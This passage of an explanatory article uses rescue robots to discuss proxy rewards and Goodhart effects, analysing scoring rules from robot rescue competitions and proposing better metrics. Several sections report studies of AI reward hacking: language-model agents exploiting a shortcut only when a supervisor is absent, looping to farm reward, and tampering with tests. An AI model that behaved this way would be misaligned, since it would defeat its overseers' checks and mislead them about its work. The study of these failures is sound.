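In the battery example, the proxy's direction is (3, 1), which has a length of √10, or about 3.16. With θ at 53 degrees, the right-hand side is about 2.5. While the robot is still using up wasted time, each unit of distance adds 3.16 finds, which is more than 2.5, so training continues. Moving an hour of searching from the rubble to the surface adds 2 finds over a distance of √2, or about 1.41 finds per unit. This is less than 2.5, so training stops with 1.6 lives saved.

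Designers have to know θ to use the rule. If they wrongly believed the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would be about 1.1, and training would continue until the robot saved only 1.0 lives. Overestimating θ is safe but can stop training too early. Suppose surface hours really saved 0.2 lives each and deep hours 0.1, which makes the count a very good proxy. Stopping at seven surface hours would then save 1.7 lives, while further training would save 2.0.

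In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

They suggest estimating the angle with an expensive way of judging the true reward, such as expert opinion. A rescue service would have to find out how many lives a sample of searches saved. Designers chose to count finds because lives saved are hard to measure, but measuring a sample is still much cheaper than measuring the outcome of every training run.

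### More capable agents

The fall can also be sudden. Skalse and colleagues describe 2022 experiments in which Pan and colleagues wrote flawed rewards for several simulated tasks and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. Pan and colleagues varied the agents' size, training time, precision of movement and quality of observation. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, a small increase in capability led to a different kind of behaviour and a sharp drop in true reward.

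A rescue robot could cross such a threshold if its reward had the doorway bug. A robot too clumsy to stay in a doorway could not exploit the bug, and its find count might track lives saved quite well. A slightly steadier robot could exploit the bug by waiting there for the whole search, and engineers could not detect this problem by testing the clumsy robot.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a set of small grid-based safety tests into text. Each agent sees one reward, while a hidden score records whether it does what the designers want. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four did badly on both measures. Training raised the visible reward and opened a gap between it and the hidden score.

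In one test, a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present. The smaller models learned to use it, and their scores on the designers' own hidden measure stayed near zero. Most runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 on the visible reward and 10 on the hidden measure. The largest model reached about 40 and 25, the best hidden score of any model, although it still exploited the supervisor's absence.

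In another test, a boat is meant to complete laps but earns reward for crossing arrows on the course. The two larger models learned to move back and forth over one arrow, which earned them about 22 in visible reward and almost nothing on the hidden score. Completing laps would have earned roughly 50 on both. The failure came from too little optimisation, because a policy with a much higher visible reward would also have done the task. The models found a fairly good trick early, and training reinforced it before they had tried anything better. A longer memory, finer feedback on individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve the problem in the tests where the team tried them. However, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger reasoning model, completed laps without any training on the task.

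More capability can help or hurt, depending on whether the best-scoring policy is also a good one. This fits AISI's finding that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. Better training helps if a rescue robot scores highest by searching the west wing, but makes the problem worse if it scores highest in the east wing or in a doorway.

The kind of gaming may change too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a progression under stronger optimisation, from exploiting the judge's biases to tampering with the tests or observations. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) finds that models can learn to predict when a scorer will accept a solution that fails the task. Training on the true reward suppressed the gaming but left much of this ability, and the models quickly resumed gaming when the flawed reward returned.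 If a robot has learned to exploit a scoring bug, a period of correct scoring may likewise not be enough for designers to trust it with the old reward again.

### When an extreme policy is the right one

Stuart Armstrong argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that a robot can be right to spend all its time on one thing, even though this looks like over-optimising. He imagines a robot that is unsure whether the correct reward is for each turn it spends on a square to the left or for each turn on a square to the right. If the left is even slightly more probable, the best policy is to go left and stay there, because moving back and forth would waste turns in between. Before anyone knew which reward would turn out more probable, even someone who cared only about the right-hand square would have accepted a policy of staying on the more probable one.

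On this account, people dislike such results because the reward leaves out something they know about their goals. They often leave out diminishing returns. Suppose a rescue robot has ten hours and assigns a 60% probability that its designers want people found and a 40% probability that they want empty rooms marked. If each hour spent on what the designers want is worth 1, spending all ten hours finding people has an expected value of 6, while an even split has an expected value of 5. But if *x* hours are worth √*x*, it is best to spend about seven hours finding people and three marking rooms.

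Armstrong's other conditions include putting the possible rewards on a common scale and giving the ideal reward a fair probability. Both matter in the building with thirty people. Suppose the robot has time to search one wing and gives equal probability to two rewards, one that counts every living person found and one that counts only trapped people.

| Wing searched | Living people found | Trapped people found | Average of the two | Average after scaling each to a maximum of 1 |
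|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 18 | 2 | 10 | 0.67 |
| West | 8 | 6 | 7 | 0.72 |

Without scaling, the robot goes east because the first reward involves larger numbers. Scaling makes it go west, where it saves three times as many people, but only if it gives the second reward a probability above about 45%. At 30% it would still go east. Armstrong expects that the ideal reward will often get too little probability because it is more complicated than the alternatives.

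The robot rewarded only for its find count fails the most basic of these conditions, because lives saved is not among the rewards it considers. Going east is optimal for the reward it has, but the designers would not have agreed to that policy in advance, since they already knew that finding someone who can walk out saves nobody. The argument does show that a one-sided search is not in itself a sign of gaming, because spending the whole battery in the west wing would be just as extreme and would be the right policy.

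## How rescue robot competitions have scored finds

Since 2000, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a search through a mock collapsed building, organisers of robot contests have scored teams on the victims they find. RoboCup, an international competition best known for robot football, added a rescue league in 2001. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, has since run two larger contests. Contest organisers place the victims themselves, so they can check every report for accuracy, which a rescue service cannot do. They have also repeatedly changed their rules, and the changes show what worried them.

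There is little direct evidence that teams gamed the scoring. *Evolution of a Performance Metric for Urban Search and Rescue Robots* (Jacoff, Weiss and Messina, 2003) says that the AAAI and RoboCup rules changed each year partly to discourage "certain unhelpful team strategies", but it doesn't describe the strategies. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) limit the number of reports "to discourage guessing", which shows that DARPA expected teams to guess but doesn't show that any team did. The scoring formulas show which tricks would have raised a team's score, but that is weaker evidence than a case of a team trying one.

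### Fifty points for each victim

In 2003 the AAAI and RoboCup contests used the same rules. Robots searched three arenas, called yellow, orange and red in order of difficulty. The victims were clothed mannequins that gave off signs of life such as heat, movement, sounds and carbon dioxide. To match figures from real earthquakes, the organisers put about half of the mannequins on the surface, 30% under light debris, 15% in voids and 5% out of sight under heavy rubble. Operators steered most of the robots by remote control.

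A mission lasted 20 minutes. A team's score was the sum, over the three arenas, of

arena weight × (points for victims − penalties) / (1 + operators)²

The weight was 0.5 for the yellow arena, 0.75 for the orange and 1 for the red. Each victim was worth up to 50 points:

| Part of the report | Points |
|---|---|
| Quality of the map | 10 if the robot drew it automatically, 5 if an operator corrected it, 1 if drawn by hand |
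| Victim's position on the map | 10 if within a cubic metre, 5 if in the next cubic metre, 1 if anywhere else |
| Signs of life | Up to 10: carbon dioxide 3, heat 3, sound 2, human shape 1, movement 1 |
| Victim's state (unconscious, semi-conscious or aware) | 5 |
| Victim's situation (such as on the surface or in a void) | 5 |
| Victim's identification tag | 10 |

A team that recognised a human shape on camera and marked it in the wrong place on a hand-drawn map would get only 3 of the 50 points. This discourages the simplest way to raise a find count, which is to rush from victim to victim and report each one without useful detail. But it could encourage a robot to stay too long with one victim, because after such a minimal find it could gain up to 47 more points by examining the same victim, about as many as by spotting 16 others.

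Claiming a sign of life that wasn't there lost a team as many points as a correct claim would have earned, so a claim raised the expected score only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. A wrong guess about the victim's state lost no points, because the category was new that year. Teams had to identify three signs of life to earn the 5 points for state, so any team that had done so should have guessed, even if it had no idea what the signs meant. Jacoff and colleagues mention that a penalty might be added later.

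Bumping lightly into a victim or part of the arena lost a team 5 points, and hurting a victim or causing a further collapse lost it 20. The better teams averaged roughly 10 to 25 points per victim, so one serious collision could cancel the points from one or two finds. These penalties are much heavier than those Dimša and colleagues used in their simulation. They could lead an operator to avoid victims in tight spaces, although the points for the tag encouraged getting close.

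The arena weights discouraged another kind of gaming, collecting easy victims and neglecting people who are hard to reach. With equally detailed reports, a victim in the red arena earned twice as many points as one in the yellow, but few robots could take advantage of this. Only two of the 17 teams that competed at the two main events of 2003 found anyone in the red arena. Because all victims in an arena had the same weight, a mannequin in plain view could earn the same 50 points as one under heavy rubble, so an operator short of time would do better to skip the buried one.

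### Tags with nobody beside them

The identification tags were new in 2003. The organisers usually put them in awkward places around a victim, so that only an agile robot with a good camera could read them. They deducted 10 points for misreading a tag. They also put tags where a victim was likely to be, whether or not one was there.

If every tag had marked a victim, teams could have built robots to search for tags instead of people, because a printed tag is easier for a camera to recognise than a faint trace of heat or carbon dioxide. Such robots would have been useless in a real collapse. Since some tags had no victim, a team that reported one without checking for signs of life risked a penalty.

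The proportion of empty tags matters, though. If a false report loses as many points as a true one gains, reporting every tag still raises the score as long as more than half of the tags have a victim beside them. Jacoff and colleagues don't give the proportion for 2003.

They compare the tags to a dog handler pointing out a spot for the dog to search, and say that the organisers wanted robots to examine such places with several sensors. The tags may have helped teams too much, because they marked the promising places, which nobody labels in a real building.

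### The team that found more victims and scored less

Jacoff and colleagues published statistics for each team under a letter instead of its name. Team A had the highest average score at the RoboCup event in Padua, but Team E found more victims per mission.

| Average per mission | Team A | Team E |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found, yellow arena | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Victims found, orange arena | 3.0 | 2.7 |
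| Victims found, red arena | 1.3 | 0 |
| Victims found, total | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Penalties | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Operators | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Score | 15.1 | 5.0 |

Team E would have ranked first by number of finds, but Team A scored three times as much. The published averages account for most of the difference. Before the arena weights and the operator divisor, Team A earned about 78 points per mission after penalties and Team E about 63. Team A found fewer victims but earned more points for each, especially in the orange arena, where it averaged 18.0 points per victim against Team E's 9.6. The arena weights then reduced the totals to about 60 and 37. Team E's total fell further because more than half of its finds were in the easiest arena.

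The rest of the gap between the two teams comes from the number of operators. Team A had one, so its total of about 60 points was divided by (1 + 1)², or 4, for a score of 15.1. Team E would have scored about 9 with one operator, but it averaged 1.6 and scored only 5.0. So about 40% of the gap had nothing to do with which victims the teams found or what they reported about them.

Whether Team A deserved to win depends on what the score is for. Rescuers would have learned more from Team A's reports about where to dig and what to bring, and it reached people in places where Team E found nobody. But a trapped person doesn't benefit from being found by one operator instead of two. The divisor was meant to encourage robots that need less human control. Such robots may save more lives in the long run, since a disaster has few spare operators, but the divisor does little to show which team searched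 better that day.

The penalty was also severe. Going from one operator to two raised the divisor from 4 to 9, so a second operator had to multiply the team's points by more than 2.25 to improve its score. If two operators found 50% more victims than one, the team's score would still fall by a third. The formula therefore stopped teams from raising their scores simply by adding staff, but it could also have led them to leave out a useful colleague.

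When a robot got stuck, the operator could ask for a reset to the starting point, but each reset counted as an extra operator. A team with one operator would therefore lose more than half its score by resetting, unless the robot then earned many more points. Late in a mission, a team would usually have done better to abandon a stuck robot. Abandoning it may also be right in a real collapse, where nobody can carry the robot back.

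At the other extreme, a team with no operator had a divisor of 1, so each point was worth four times as much as it was to a team with one operator. Two teams at the AAAI event in Acapulco averaged zero operators, and both scored zero. The fully autonomous robots there explored parts of the yellow arena but could not identify victims or produce maps, according to Jacoff and colleagues, so the low divisor did not help their teams.

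### Loopholes the organisers noticed

Jacoff and colleagues point out several weaknesses in their own rules. The formula counted only the people in the operator station during the mission, although any number of others could help set up the station beforehand. Teams had ten minutes to set up, but nobody enforced a penalty for taking longer. A team that needed five people could therefore appear to need only one. The organisers were considering counting both set-up time and helpers in the following year's competition.

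The organisers also saw that operators usually spotted a possible victim on video and only then used the other sensors to confirm signs of life. This was a sensible response to the rules rather than a trick, because most mannequins were at least partly visible, but it would miss people whom a camera cannot see. Jacoff and colleagues proposed including signs of life with no obvious visual cue, so that robots would have to use other sensors to find them. This is the clearest record from 2003 of competitors adapting to the contest in a way that the organisers wanted to change.

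A third proposal was to interfere with the radio links during missions, since radio often fails in collapsed buildings. A contest with perfect radio favours robots that depend on a distant operator. Scoring robots under those conditions would be an example of extremal Goodhart, because the score would depend on conditions that disappear in a real disaster.

One scoring rule probably encouraged risk-taking. The organisers added up each team's mission scores but dropped the lowest, so that a single breakdown would not ruin the team's chances. A team could therefore take a risk in one mission, such as sending its robot straight into the red arena, and discard the score if it failed, which rescuers at a real site cannot do.

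### A fixed number of reports underground

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, robots searched tunnels, underground buildings and caves for objects on a list that included backpacks, mobile phones and manikins representing survivors. A report earned one point if it named the right kind of object and placed it within five metres of its true position. A wrong report lost no points but used up one of the team's limited number of reports.

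Such a limit prevents a team from reporting every shadow, but it works differently from a penalty. Suppose a course holds 20 objects, and a team may send 40 reports and is sure of 15 finds. It can use the other 25 reports on wild guesses, because an unused report is worth nothing. For this team *c*, the loss from a false find, is zero. A team with 100 plausible sightings has to choose among them, because every weak guess takes the place of a better one. The limit encourages teams to rank their sightings and send the most likely ones first, which would also help a busy rescue crew. But it also encourages them to use up any leftover reports on guesses, which wouldn't help the crew.

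The five-metre tolerance also means that an object can be anywhere in a circle of 79 square metres around the reported point, possibly on the other side of a wall. If a scoreboard shows at once whether a report has earned a point, a team with reports to spare can move a rejected report a few metres and try again. It would then be using the score to locate the object, which rescuers cannot do.

Every object was worth one point, so a backpack counted as much as a person. Team CoSTAR won the second round, in an unfinished nuclear power plant in Washington State, with 16 points, according to The Robot Report's *Team CoSTAR wins Urban Circuit of DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2020), but that total does not show how many survivors the team found. Equal scoring is reasonable for a contest in exploring and mapping, but if it were used to reward rescue robots, it would lead them to look for whatever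 object is easiest to recognise.

### From finding casualties to assessing them

DARPA's next contest, the Triage Challenge, ran from 2024 to 2026 and was named for the process of deciding which casualties need treatment first. Drones and ground robots searched a mock disaster for actors and manikins posing as casualties, and reported their injuries from a distance. According to DARPA (2026), the courses had 9–18 casualties in the first year and 18–30 in the second, with up to 50 planned for the final.

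DARPA (2024) attributes success in the first event to quickly and accurately recognizing signs of injury such as heavy bleeding and blocked airways. In 2025, according to DARPA, a run's score was the points for correctly identified "injury components" minus penalties for wrong submissions. A robot that located somebody but reported nothing about their injuries would therefore have gained little.

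In 2025, as with Teams A and E in 2003, the team that found the most casualties did not have the highest score. DART, a team from the research organisation Battelle, won with 728 points over two runs. RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, came second with 630, but the university's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again* reports that it received the "No One Left Behind" award for finding the most casualties.

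Two runs are a small sample, though. DART beat RoboScout 536 to 383 in one and lost 247 to 192 in the other, where three teams did better than DART. A few more runs might have changed the order, so the result is good evidence that the two measures can disagree but weak evidence about which team was better.

### Speed and false alarms at Gate 1

For the final in November 2026, DARPA split the contest into four separate tests, called gates, and a lane in which robots worked with human medics. Gate 1 comes closest to rewarding a find count. Robots had 15 minutes to locate casualties, and the score was

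100 × [sum over all intervals of (*L* − 0.5*K*)] / (*C* × *T*)

rounded to a whole number, with a minimum of zero. DARPA divided the run into *T* intervals of five seconds, which makes 180. *C* is the number of casualties on the course. For each interval, *L* is the number of casualties found so far and *K* is the number of false alarms so far.

Because the sum includes every interval, a find earns credit from the moment the report arrives until the end of the run. A casualty found after one minute earns 14/15 of the maximum, while one found after 12 minutes earns 3/15. This discourages teams from holding back reports until they have checked them all. But the people who are hardest to reach usually take longest to find, so finding them earns the least credit.

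Suppose there are 20 casualties. One team finds ten of them at the three-minute mark and nobody afterwards, while another finds 16 at a steady rate over the whole run. If neither raises a false alarm, both score 40. DARPA partly corrected for this by separately requiring a team to find at least 60% of the casualties to win the Gate 1 prize, which excludes the first team. Once a team reaches 60%, only the score gives it a reason to look for the rest, and that reason is small.

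A false alarm loses half the points that a find at the same moment would earn, so *c* is 0.5 and a report raises the expected score if the probability of a casualty is above one third. This threshold stays the same throughout the run because the reward and the penalty shrink in proportion. In the building with thirty people, it would leave all eight trapped people unreported, as a penalty of 1 did.

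DARPA's rules don't explain the choice of 0.5. It would be right if a wasted check did half as much harm as a find did good. That is ten times the 0.05 calculated earlier for a 15-minute check by a rescue crew, but some casualties in this contest needed treatment for bleeding within five minutes. A medic who walks to an empty spot might arrive too late for one of them.

The time remaining does affect how long a robot should spend checking a possible casualty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the casualty is real, and a closer look would settle the question. If nothing else needs the robot's attention, the look is worthwhile as long as it takes less than half of the remaining time. With 12 minutes left, the robot could spend up to six minutes looking, but with two minutes left, it should report immediately if looking would take more than one. The formula therefore encourages hastier reports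 towards the end, when the medics in a real emergency might be busiest.

The minimum score of zero also gives a team an incentive to report every faint sighting once its false alarms would otherwise put its total well below zero. Further false alarms would not lower its score, though each one would harm a real rescue service.

Several smaller rules also restrict how teams can report. The behaviour in the last column is inferred from the rules, not observed.

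| Rule | What it blocks | What it could encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Each reported casualty can match only one real casualty, and the reverse | Earning credit twice for one person | Reporting someone in a group twice, in case the second report matches a neighbour |
| Teams cannot withdraw or correct a report at Gate 1 | Reporting early and fixing mistakes later | Leaving known errors in the record |
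| DARPA rejects reports beyond a limit it does not announce | Planning to use up every spare report | Learning the rough limit from rejections over several runs |
| Event staff wear yellow vests and helmets, and usually stay in marked zones | False alarms caused by staff | Ignoring anyone in yellow, including a casualty |
| A collision with a casualty ends the run | Accepting injuries for the sake of more finds | Keeping away from people in confined spaces |

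DARPA matches reports to casualties by location, using zones with a radius of at least two metres, and a report must also give the correct floor. The scoring program counts a casualty reported under two identity numbers as two people. The second report cannot match the same person, so it presumably counts as a false alarm, which is stricter than merging nearby reports.

Under the 2003 penalties, a team could make up for hurting a mannequin by finding another one. DARPA's collision rule doesn't allow this, which makes sense when the casualties are live actors. DARPA's rules also forbid robots to dig or otherwise alter the course, so a team cannot raise its score that way.

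In 2003, an operator could look at the video and decide what counted as a victim. In the Triage Challenge, operators could steer a robot in some circumstances, but they could not mark a casualty on an image or confirm an assessment that the robot proposed. A robot's score at Gate 1 therefore depends more on the robot and less on its operator's eyesight.

### Where a guess costs nothing

The other three gates tested what robots could determine about casualties. At Gate 2 they had five minutes to put each person into one of five categories, such as urgent because of bleeding, non-urgent and able to walk, or dead. DARPA supplied the casualties' positions in advance and used the same formula as at Gate 1, with wrong assessments in place of false alarms.

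A robot that guessed at random among the five categories would lose points, because it would be right 20% of the time and would need to be right more than a third of the time to gain points overall. But it could do better by always choosing a common category. If half of the casualties could walk and had no serious injury, a robot that put everyone in that category as soon as it had their picture would score up to 25 points without assessing anybody. It would also label every bleeding casualty as non-urgent. Its team could not win the prize for the gate, which required 60% accuracy, but the points would still have counted towards a place in the later rounds.

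Gates 3 and 4 had no reward for speed. Most of their scores took the form

correct answers / (correct + wrong + missing answers)

A wrong answer about a casualty's alertness or priority for evacuation at Gate 3, or about heart or breathing rate at Gate 4, lowers the score exactly as much as a blank. To maximize its score, a robot should therefore always answer, however uncertain its estimate. At Gate 4, for example, an estimate of the breathing rate counted as correct if it was within three breaths per minute. A robot that reported 16 for everyone would be right about anybody breathing 13 to 19 times a minute, which includes many adults at rest. DARPA made this strategy less effective by using casualties with different levels of activity.

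The formula stops a team from keeping its accuracy high by answering only the easy cases. But it scores a made-up pulse no lower than a blank answer, and a medic would probably prefer the blank.

Reports of injuries at Gate 3 were different, because a robot could add any number of imaginary ones. Each injury invented on a healthy part of the body added a wrong answer without reducing the number missing. When a team's score on injuries is *D*, a false injury lowers the score by roughly *D* times as much as a correct one raises it. At a score of 0.5, reporting an injury raises the expected score if the report has more than about a one in three chance of being right. At a score near zero, almost any guess raises it, so the formula discourages guessing least among the least accurate teams.

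### Lives saved as a fifth of the score

In the final's other lane, human medics entered the course ten minutes after the robots and used the robots' reports to find and treat casualties. Teams had tried working with medics in a special event the year before, according to DARPA (2025). Casualties with life-threatening injuries now had a set time at which they would die unless a medic reached them. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* lists five weighted measures, and the formulas are in the rules:

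| Measure | Weight | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties treated | 20% | Urgent casualties treated in time, divided by the number expected to die during the run |
| Rapid location | 25% | The Gate 1 formula, over 25 minutes |
| Rapid triage | 25% | The Gate 2 formula, over 15 minutes |
| Evacuation priority | 15% | Correct answers, divided by correct, wrong and missing answers |
| Evacuation bonus | 15% | Casualties correctly chosen for immediate evacuation, divided by seats available |

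The first measure is much closer to lives saved than a find count is. Treating somebody who would have survived anyway earns nothing, so this measure gives the robots no reason to lead medics to the walking wounded. DARPA could use this measure because it had decided in advance who would die and when, which nobody knows in a real disaster.

The score is still a proxy, because DARPA tracked the medics' positions and counted a casualty as treated if a medic arrived with enough time left to treat the injuries. The formula also compares the result with a disaster in which nobody gets treatment, while the true goal is to save people who would have died without the robot. It therefore credits the team with some casualties that two medics would have saved by searching on their own. Runs with the same medics and no robots would show how many, as the runs without robots did for Dimša and colleagues.

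The weight of 20% is low for the measure closest to the goal, possibly because this measure depends on the medics' speed and skill as well as the robots', whereas location and triage depend only on the machines. The low weight matters because teams could also earn a separate 15-point bonus if their robots worked autonomously for at least 60% of the run. Suppose ten casualties will die without treatment, and two teams are equal on the other four measures. One team's medics save all ten, but its operators steer the robots for half of the run. The other team's medics save three, and its robots qualify for the bonus. The first team gets 20 points, and the second gets 21, with 6 for the casualties saved and 15 for the bonus.

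This probably didn't happen often, since teams had to show the same level of autonomy at the first three gates to enter the lane. Because the cutoff is sharp, a team can steer its robots for up to 40% of the run without losing points, but loses 15 points if it steers for a few seconds longer. DARPA counted steering time as the time an operator spent inside a marked zone around the controls, so a robot could count as autonomous while hovering in place and doing nothing useful.

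The location and triage measures leave out casualties who die during the run, which could also make the score serve its purpose less well. DARPA gives teams the positions of these people on request, so the exclusion prevents a team from copying the list and claiming the finds. But suppose the robots find 15 of 20 casualties straight away and the five they miss die. If DARPA also removes those five from the total, the proportion found rises from 75% to 100%. The deaths would then lower the team's score only through the measure that counts for a fifth of it.

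A team got no credit for a casualty's evacuation priority unless it also submitted the person's alertness and a heart or breathing rate. This kept teams from earning credit by guessing the priority alone. However, DARPA did not score the alertness and vital signs in this lane, so a robot could meet the requirement with invented values.

The evacuation bonus handles limited resources better. DARPA told teams in advance how many seats the first vehicles had, between 4 and 12, and a team could select only that many people. A wrong choice carries no separate penalty, so a team should fill every seat even when unsure. This incentive seems right because the vehicles set the limit and leaving a seat empty wouldn't help anyone.

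### The November 2026 result

DARPA held the final of its Triage Challenge at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas. In the scenario, a tornado had just struck an outdoor market, leaving 54 casualties. Some were in collapsed buildings and basements or slumped in cars, while others lay in the open or walked around asking for help. Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize, using custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots.

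The team that had found the most casualties in 2025 without winning came first a year later, under a formula that gave a quarter of its weight to locating casualties quickly. The new formula may not explain the win, because the course and the competing robots had also changed, and the five measures did not decide the prize alone. Only two teams reached the last round, based on their best daytime and best night-time runs, and a single run then decided the winner. Choosing teams by their best runs favours lucky ones, and a single final run leaves little chance for luck to even out.

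## Choosing what to reward

Unlike DARPA, a rescue service cannot decide in advance who will die, so it has to choose among imperfect measures. It can observe some of them quickly, but these are only loosely related to the number of lives saved. More closely related measures take longer to observe and are uncertain.

The choice of reward also depends on whether the robot receives it in a simulator or a real building. A program can run the same simulated disaster with and without the robot and compare the number of deaths, which is impossible in a real building.

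### Six candidate measures

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, lists properties to weigh when choosing a measure, including what the data cost, how soon the result arrives, how easy the measure is to understand, and who could corrupt it. Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining, before adopting a measure, how people could game it. The table gives the results for six measures.

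| Measure | What somebody must observe | When the result arrives | Gaming it stops | Gaming it leaves or creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified finds | Whether a living person is at each reported spot, and whether the list already includes them | Minutes to hours | False and repeated finds | Collecting people in plain view |
| Finds weighted by urgency | The same, plus each person's condition and whether they are trapped | Minutes to hours, or after digging | Collecting people who could walk out | Exaggerating urgency, or arriving late so that people are in worse condition |
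| Share of people present who are found | Everyone who was there, including those the robot missed | Days or weeks, once crews have cleared the rubble | Choosing crowded buildings to get a higher count | Leaving missing people out of the total, and still favouring easy finds |
| Area searched and probability of detection | Where the robot went, and how reliably it detects people there | Immediately, if earlier tests measured its reliability | Avoiding places that may be empty | Overstating reliability, and favouring open ground |
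| People brought out alive | Who came out alive, and whose report led to them | Hours to days | False finds, and reports too vague to dig on | Claiming people who would have walked out, and avoiding long digs |
| Estimated lives saved compared with no robot | Who survived, plus an estimate of who would have survived anyway | Weeks or months | Claiming people who needed no help | Biasing the estimate |

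Suppose again that the robot can search only one wing of the building with thirty people. It finds everyone alive there, and crews free everyone it finds trapped. The wings are the same size, and the urgency measure gives 1 for a trapped person and 0.1 for someone on the surface.

| Measure | East wing | West wing | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified finds | 18 | 8 | East |
| Finds weighted by urgency | 3.6 | 6.2 | West |
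| Share of the building's living people found | 69% | 31% | East |
| Share of the building searched | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| People found who come out alive | 18 | 8 | East |
| Everyone who comes out of the building alive | 20 | 24 | West |
| Lives saved compared with no robot | 2 | 6 | West |

Rewarding a robot for the share of people it finds, rather than the number, helps when an operator chooses between buildings, because a crowded building no longer automatically gives a higher score. It doesn't help when the choice is between two wings of a building with 26 people in it, because the number found in either wing is divided by the same 26. If the total included only the people in the wing the robot searched, a robot that found everyone there would score 100% whichever wing it chose.

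Weighting the reward by urgency sends the robot west. But if the robot judges who is trapped, it can get ten times the reward for a man on the surface by reporting him as trapped.

The number of survivors is a good guide only if it includes everyone in the building, whether or not the robot found them. The 18 people on the surface survive under either policy, so they add the same amount to both scores, and the difference of four is the difference in lives saved. To compare two policies, designers can therefore count the survivors under each without working out who would have survived anyway, as long as the disasters are comparable.

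Real disasters differ too much for a rescue service to compare policies well by counting survivors. Suppose the number of survivors per building varies with a standard deviation of 10, for reasons unrelated to the robot. To detect an average difference of four survivors per building with reasonable confidence (twice its standard error), the service would need about 50 collapsed buildings for each policy, which a simulator could generate in an afternoon.

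Training in a simulator is thus the best place to reward lives saved. The reward is only as good as the simulator's assumptions about who can walk out and how long trapped people survive. If a programmer wrongly assumed that people on the surface would die without help, the robot would learn to go east to find them. In the field, it is more practical to reward verified finds of trapped people, but the robot then gets no credit for showing that a place is empty.

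### Credit for clearing empty ground

Search theory, which grew out of the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War, offers a way to give that credit. Its basic rule is

probability of success = probability of area × probability of detection

The probability of area is the chance that the person is in the place searched. The probability of detection is the chance that the searcher finds them if they are there.

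Suppose one person is missing, with a 60% chance of being in the west wing, 30% in the east and 10% somewhere else. If a robot searches the west wing and has an 80% chance of detecting the person if they are there, its probability of finding them is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48.

If the robot finds nobody, the search has still been useful. The chance that the person was in the west wing and the robot missed them was 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, and the chance of finding nobody was 0.52. The probability that the person is in the west wing therefore falls to 0.12/0.52, or 23%, while the probability for the east wing rises to 58%, so the next team should search the east wing.

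Designers can reward the robot for its chance of finding someone, whether or not it does. Suppose a wing has a 60% chance of holding a survivor, and a search would detect that survivor 80% of the time. Searching the wing then earns 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, even if the robot finds no one. The robot has no reason to avoid places that may be empty, and a lucky find doesn't raise the reward for a poor search. If the first search finds no one, the chance that someone is there falls to 23%, so a second search would earn only 0.23 × 0.8, or 0.18, and the reward would keep falling with each further unsuccessful search.

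Thoroughness has diminishing returns within a single search too. For a searcher whose path is more or less random, a standard formula is

probability of detection = 1 − e^(−coverage)

where coverage is the area the sensors have effectively swept, divided by the area of the place. Coverage of 1 gives a 63% chance of detection, 2 gives 86% and 3 gives 95%. The third sweep adds only 9 percentage points, so the robot would often do better to move on.

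The main danger is an exaggerated probability of detection. Suppose the robot rushes through the west wing and finds nobody. At that speed it would detect a person who was there only 30% of the time, but the planners still assume 80%. They will think there is a 23% chance that the person is in the wing, when the chance is really 51%. A false find wastes a crew's time, but this error could make crews abandon the place where somebody is most likely to be. The probability of detection should therefore come from tests with people hidden in similar rubble, much as Greatbatch and colleagues tested search dogs, and it should depend on how the robot moved during the search.

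Search theory also doesn't specify whom to search for. If planners add up the detection probabilities for every living person in the example building, the expected number of finds for a robot with 80% detection is 14.4 in the east wing and 6.4 in the west. If they include only trapped people, it is 1.6 in the east and 4.8 in the west. The formula is the same, but planners using it would send the robot to the west wing, where more people need rescue, only if they counted trapped people alone.

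### Rewarding honest probabilities

Instead of reporting a person or staying silent, a robot can state how probable it is that somebody is there. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula under which a forecaster gets the best average score by stating its actual estimate. One example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

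Suppose the robot estimates a 0.3 chance that somebody is behind a slab. The outcome is 1 if a living person is there and 0 if not.

| Stated probability | Penalty if somebody is there | Penalty if nobody is there | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

The honest answer has the lowest average penalty. If *q* is the robot's estimate and *p* is the probability it states, the average penalty is

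(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so any exaggeration or understatement costs the robot something.

Crews can then set their own threshold for checking a report and raise it when checks take longer, without changing the robot's policy.

The second term, *q*(1 − *q*), is why the Brier score doesn't direct the search. The robot can't reduce this term by changing what it reports, but it can choose spots where the term is already small. A spot with an even chance of holding somebody has an average penalty of 0.25, while one with a 1% chance has a penalty of about 0.01. If designers average the score over the spots the robot chooses to report on, the robot can score very well by describing bare concrete and people in plain view. It would have no reason to approach the uncertain spaces under the west wing.

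Designers could instead score the robot on a fixed list of spots covering the whole building, which would reward it for investigating uncertain ones. But a warm shape on the surface can be as uncertain as one in a deep void, and the robot would look first at whichever was easier to reach. The designers would still need a separate reward for finding the people who most need help.

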